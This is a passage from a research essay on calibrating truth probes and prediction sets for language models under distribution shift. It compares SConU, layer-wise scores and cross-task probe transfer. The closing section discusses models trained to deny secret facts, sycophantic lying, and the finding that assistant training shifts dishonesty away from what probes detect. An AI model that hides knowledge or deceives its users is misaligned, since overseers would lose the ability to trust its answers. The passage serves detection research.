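Here dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the full list of scores before and after swapping calibration question i with the new question. The researcher fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration question in advance. w̃ᵢ is the weight for question i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights.

The weights help when some calibration questions resemble the new one more than others. Suppose a company collects questions over time, and the kind of question changed suddenly 300 questions ago. If each question's weight is 1% lower than the weight of the question after it, coverage falls by at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points. The company needs only a rough idea of how its questions change. If they haven't changed at all, these weights don't reduce coverage, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues' method has no guarantee in that case if its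 weights are wrong.

When all the calibration questions come from one source and the new question comes from another, coverage falls below the target by at most the distance between the two distributions of scores. With a target of 90%, coverage is at least 85% if the distance is 0.05, and at least 40% if it is 0.5.

This distance is measured between scores, so it can be small even when the questions are very different. For example, a probe might score correct answers to questions about novels much as it scores correct answers to questions about buses. A threshold calibrated on one kind of question would then work nearly as well on the other.

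Sampling failures can make the distance large even with a good probe. Suppose the samples lack an admissible answer for 20% of the calibration questions and 50% of the hard ones. The probability of an infinite score is then 0.2 under one distribution and 0.5 under the other, so the distance is at least 0.3. With a target of 75%, the highest coverage the bound can guarantee is 45%.

When the hard questions have no labels, a researcher doesn't know how the probe scores correct answers or how often sampling fails, and can only assume how far these questions are from the calibration questions. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new question comes from a distribution unlike that of the earlier data.

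### Refusing unusual questions

A system could also decline to answer questions that look different from the calibration set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this with a statistical test. They measure how uncertain the model is about each question by its predictive entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. For a new question with uncertainty u, they compute

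p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uncertainty at least u) / (n + 1)

and refuse to answer if p is too small. With 499 calibration questions, nine of which are at least as uncertain as the new one, p is 10/500, or 0.02. A system that refuses whenever p is at most 0.05 would reject this question. If the new questions really were exchangeable with the old ones, it would reject at most 5% of them.

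A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if the prediction set for that question, calibrated on the other calibration questions, contains the correct answer. This can lower p but never raise it, so SConU-Pro refuses at least as many questions as the basic version.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, most with ten options, in 14 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another. When they calibrated on psychology questions with a target risk of 28%, the failure rate exceeded the target in most other subjects and reached 83% in mathematics. After the basic test removed unusual questions, the failure rate in mathematics was 15%.

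The 15% applies only to the questions the model still answered, and the model didn't get better at mathematics. When Wang and colleagues calibrated SConU-Pro on psychology or biology, every remaining question had a set of exactly one option, and most of the failure rates were zero, so the test probably kept only questions that were easy for the model.

The test doesn't require answers to the new questions, so it is the easiest of these remedies to apply to questions whose answers can't be checked. But it compares only the model's uncertainty. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, its uncertainty is low and the question passes. A large p also isn't evidence that a question is exchangeable with the calibration set. For example, a question about a disputed medical treatment could have the same entropy as one about a well-known novel, even though the probe ranks the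 correct answer far lower for the medical question.

### Layer-wise Information across subjects

A better score could reduce the damage without changing the calibration method. *Beyond Surface Statistics* uses the same MMLU-Pro design to compare its own score with SConU-Pro. Its score combines answer frequency with Layer-wise Information, which measures how much the question raises an answer's probability across the model's layers. The table gives averages over pairs of different subjects.

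| Model | Failure rate, SConU-Pro | Failure rate, Layer-wise | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 15.3% | 12.8% | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 2.18 | 1.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 11.4% | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 14.8% | 12.3% | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| **Average** | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.17 | 1.80 |

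For all five models, the layer-wise score gave smaller sets, and fewer of them failed to include a correct answer. The reduction in size was largest on hard transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. When the researchers grouped the sets by size and looked at failures within each group, four models improved, but Vicuna-13B got slightly worse.

The paper claims better results in practice but says that internal representations do not restore formal validity when the subject changes. It gives no target risk for these averages, so they show which score did better but not whether either met a target. An average over pairs of subjects can also hide a pair with a very high failure rate.

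Psychology and mathematics exams both have known answers and a short list of options, so a model that samples 50 replies per question will often pick the right one. An open question that nobody can answer differs from either exam in more ways than the exams differ from each other.

### How well truth probes transfer

A trained probe can also fail because the direction it learned on one kind of question may not indicate truth on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most had an AUROC above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't seen, but this is weak evidence for a general truth signal. A score based on the model's output probabilities did about as well in most cases, so little of the transfer depended on hidden states.

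The remaining transfer was mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one factual recall dataset to another or from one common-sense reasoning dataset to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several skill-specific notions of truth.

Their measure can also overstate how well a probe works on a new dataset. If a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.2 for example, they recorded 0.8 because the signal was present but reversed. A user without labels wouldn't know about the reversal and would get a prediction set that favours wrong answers.

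Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the strongest case against a general direction. They used seven datasets covering factual recall, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, pointed in similar directions and transferred well, but for most pairs of datasets the directions weren't similar and the probes transferred poorly. Probes trained on six datasets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself, and using a more complex probe made of 16 small networks didn't help.

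They then tested whether conformal calibration could make the probes safe to use on an unseen task. They calibrated a threshold so that the probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers, and tested it on the task they had left out.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
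| Split conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Split conformal prediction met the target on average, but in a fifth of cases the probe accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. The multi-task version, which allows for differences between tasks, was much safer but rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. The guarantee here limits how many wrong answers are accepted. Coverage instead limits how many correct answers are lost, so the corresponding danger for a prediction set is a threshold that removes most correct answers on the new task.

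Two studies report similar failures with other methods. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in six domains. Their AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained on two datasets and tested on a third, and neither its new probe nor an ordinary linear one transferred reliably.

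By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on simple statements generalise well, including to question answering. The best evidence for a general direction comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

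The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. (Some of these changes may not be lies, since an expert's opinion is a reason to reconsider.) In the other, the prompt asked for false statements, so a true statement went against what the user expected. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so there is a single direction that works for all of them.

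Ying and colleagues also question the usual measure of similarity between two probes, the cosine of the angle between them. A model's activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions, so the remaining dimensions add noise to the cosine. When they gave more weight to the dimensions that vary most, similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes with a cosine near zero may therefore still agree on most real examples.

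These findings are compatible with those of Azizian and colleagues. Ying and colleagues found a shared direction by training on labelled examples of every type, including the lies. Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training and could not find a direction that worked for it. Someone with uncheckable questions faces the same problem as Azizian and colleagues, because they have no labelled examples of the target task. Ying and colleagues also used mostly short written statements, while Azizian and colleagues used answers the model had generated itself.

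How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer using only affirmative statements would have had no reason to avoid the early layers.

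Poulis and colleagues also made the tasks harder by adding steps. For statements that required counting several cities or doing arithmetic, the truth signal appeared only in later layers, and transfer got worse after a few steps. This is discouraging because many uncheckable questions are hard to check precisely because they take long reasoning. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the probes' directions and could improve transfer to factual recall, so the calibration and test prompts should at least use the same wording.

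Even a probe that ranks answers perfectly on a new task may need a new threshold, because all its scores there may be lower. Calibrating the new task separately would fix this, but that requires annotated examples, as Cherian and colleagues note for their group-wise method.

### Answers a model withholds

The samples can also lack the right answer because the model has learned to hide it. On ordinary calibration questions, sampling fails because the model lacks the fact, has trouble recalling it or assigns a wrong answer higher probability. If training has taught a model to deny a particular fact, drawing more samples may only produce more denials. The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass could then be zero, and the model's uncertainty could be low enough to pass SConU's test. Coverage is averaged over all questions, so the method could meet a 90% target while missing every answer about the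 hidden fact.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues studied this problem by training models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested whether various techniques helped a second model, the auditor, guess the secret.

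The most effective technique in most settings was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. Methods that translated activations into words or recognisable features also helped, though usually less. So sampling may still recover a withheld answer, and it would be sensible to add prefilled replies to a candidate set. However, a secret that researchers added in a short round of training may be easier to extract than one a model acquired in some other way.

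Neither group of methods scores a list of candidates with a truth probe. One could argue that such a probe would still help, because the researcher can take candidates from an outside list and the model doesn't have to generate an answer. If a model responded that it didn't know who makes the B58, the researcher could pair the question with every bus maker and see which one scores highest.

This assumes that the list contains the answer, which is easy to ensure for bus makers and hard for an unknown plan. It also assumes that training the model to deny the fact left its internal representation intact, and that a probe trained on honest answers can still read it. The results on lying are a reason to doubt that last assumption. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please the user in two base Llama models, which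 had not yet been trained as assistants. In the assistant versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion one. Later training can apparently move one kind of dishonesty away from the direction that an ordinary probe detects.

The information may still be there when ordinary truth probes fail. They failed in the lying game studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, but a probe fitted to both honest and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.000 at the final layer. Fitting that probe required labelled examples of deception. Researchers can produce such examples by training models to hide facts the researchers already know, and could also use them to calibrate a threshold. The guarantee would then cover secrets of that kind, but extending it to a secret nobody planted would again require that secret to be exchangeable with the planted ones.

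A ranking can be useful without any guarantee if the candidate answers are easy to check, as with a password or the location of a hidden file. The probe then only has to rank the correct answer high enough for somebody to try it.
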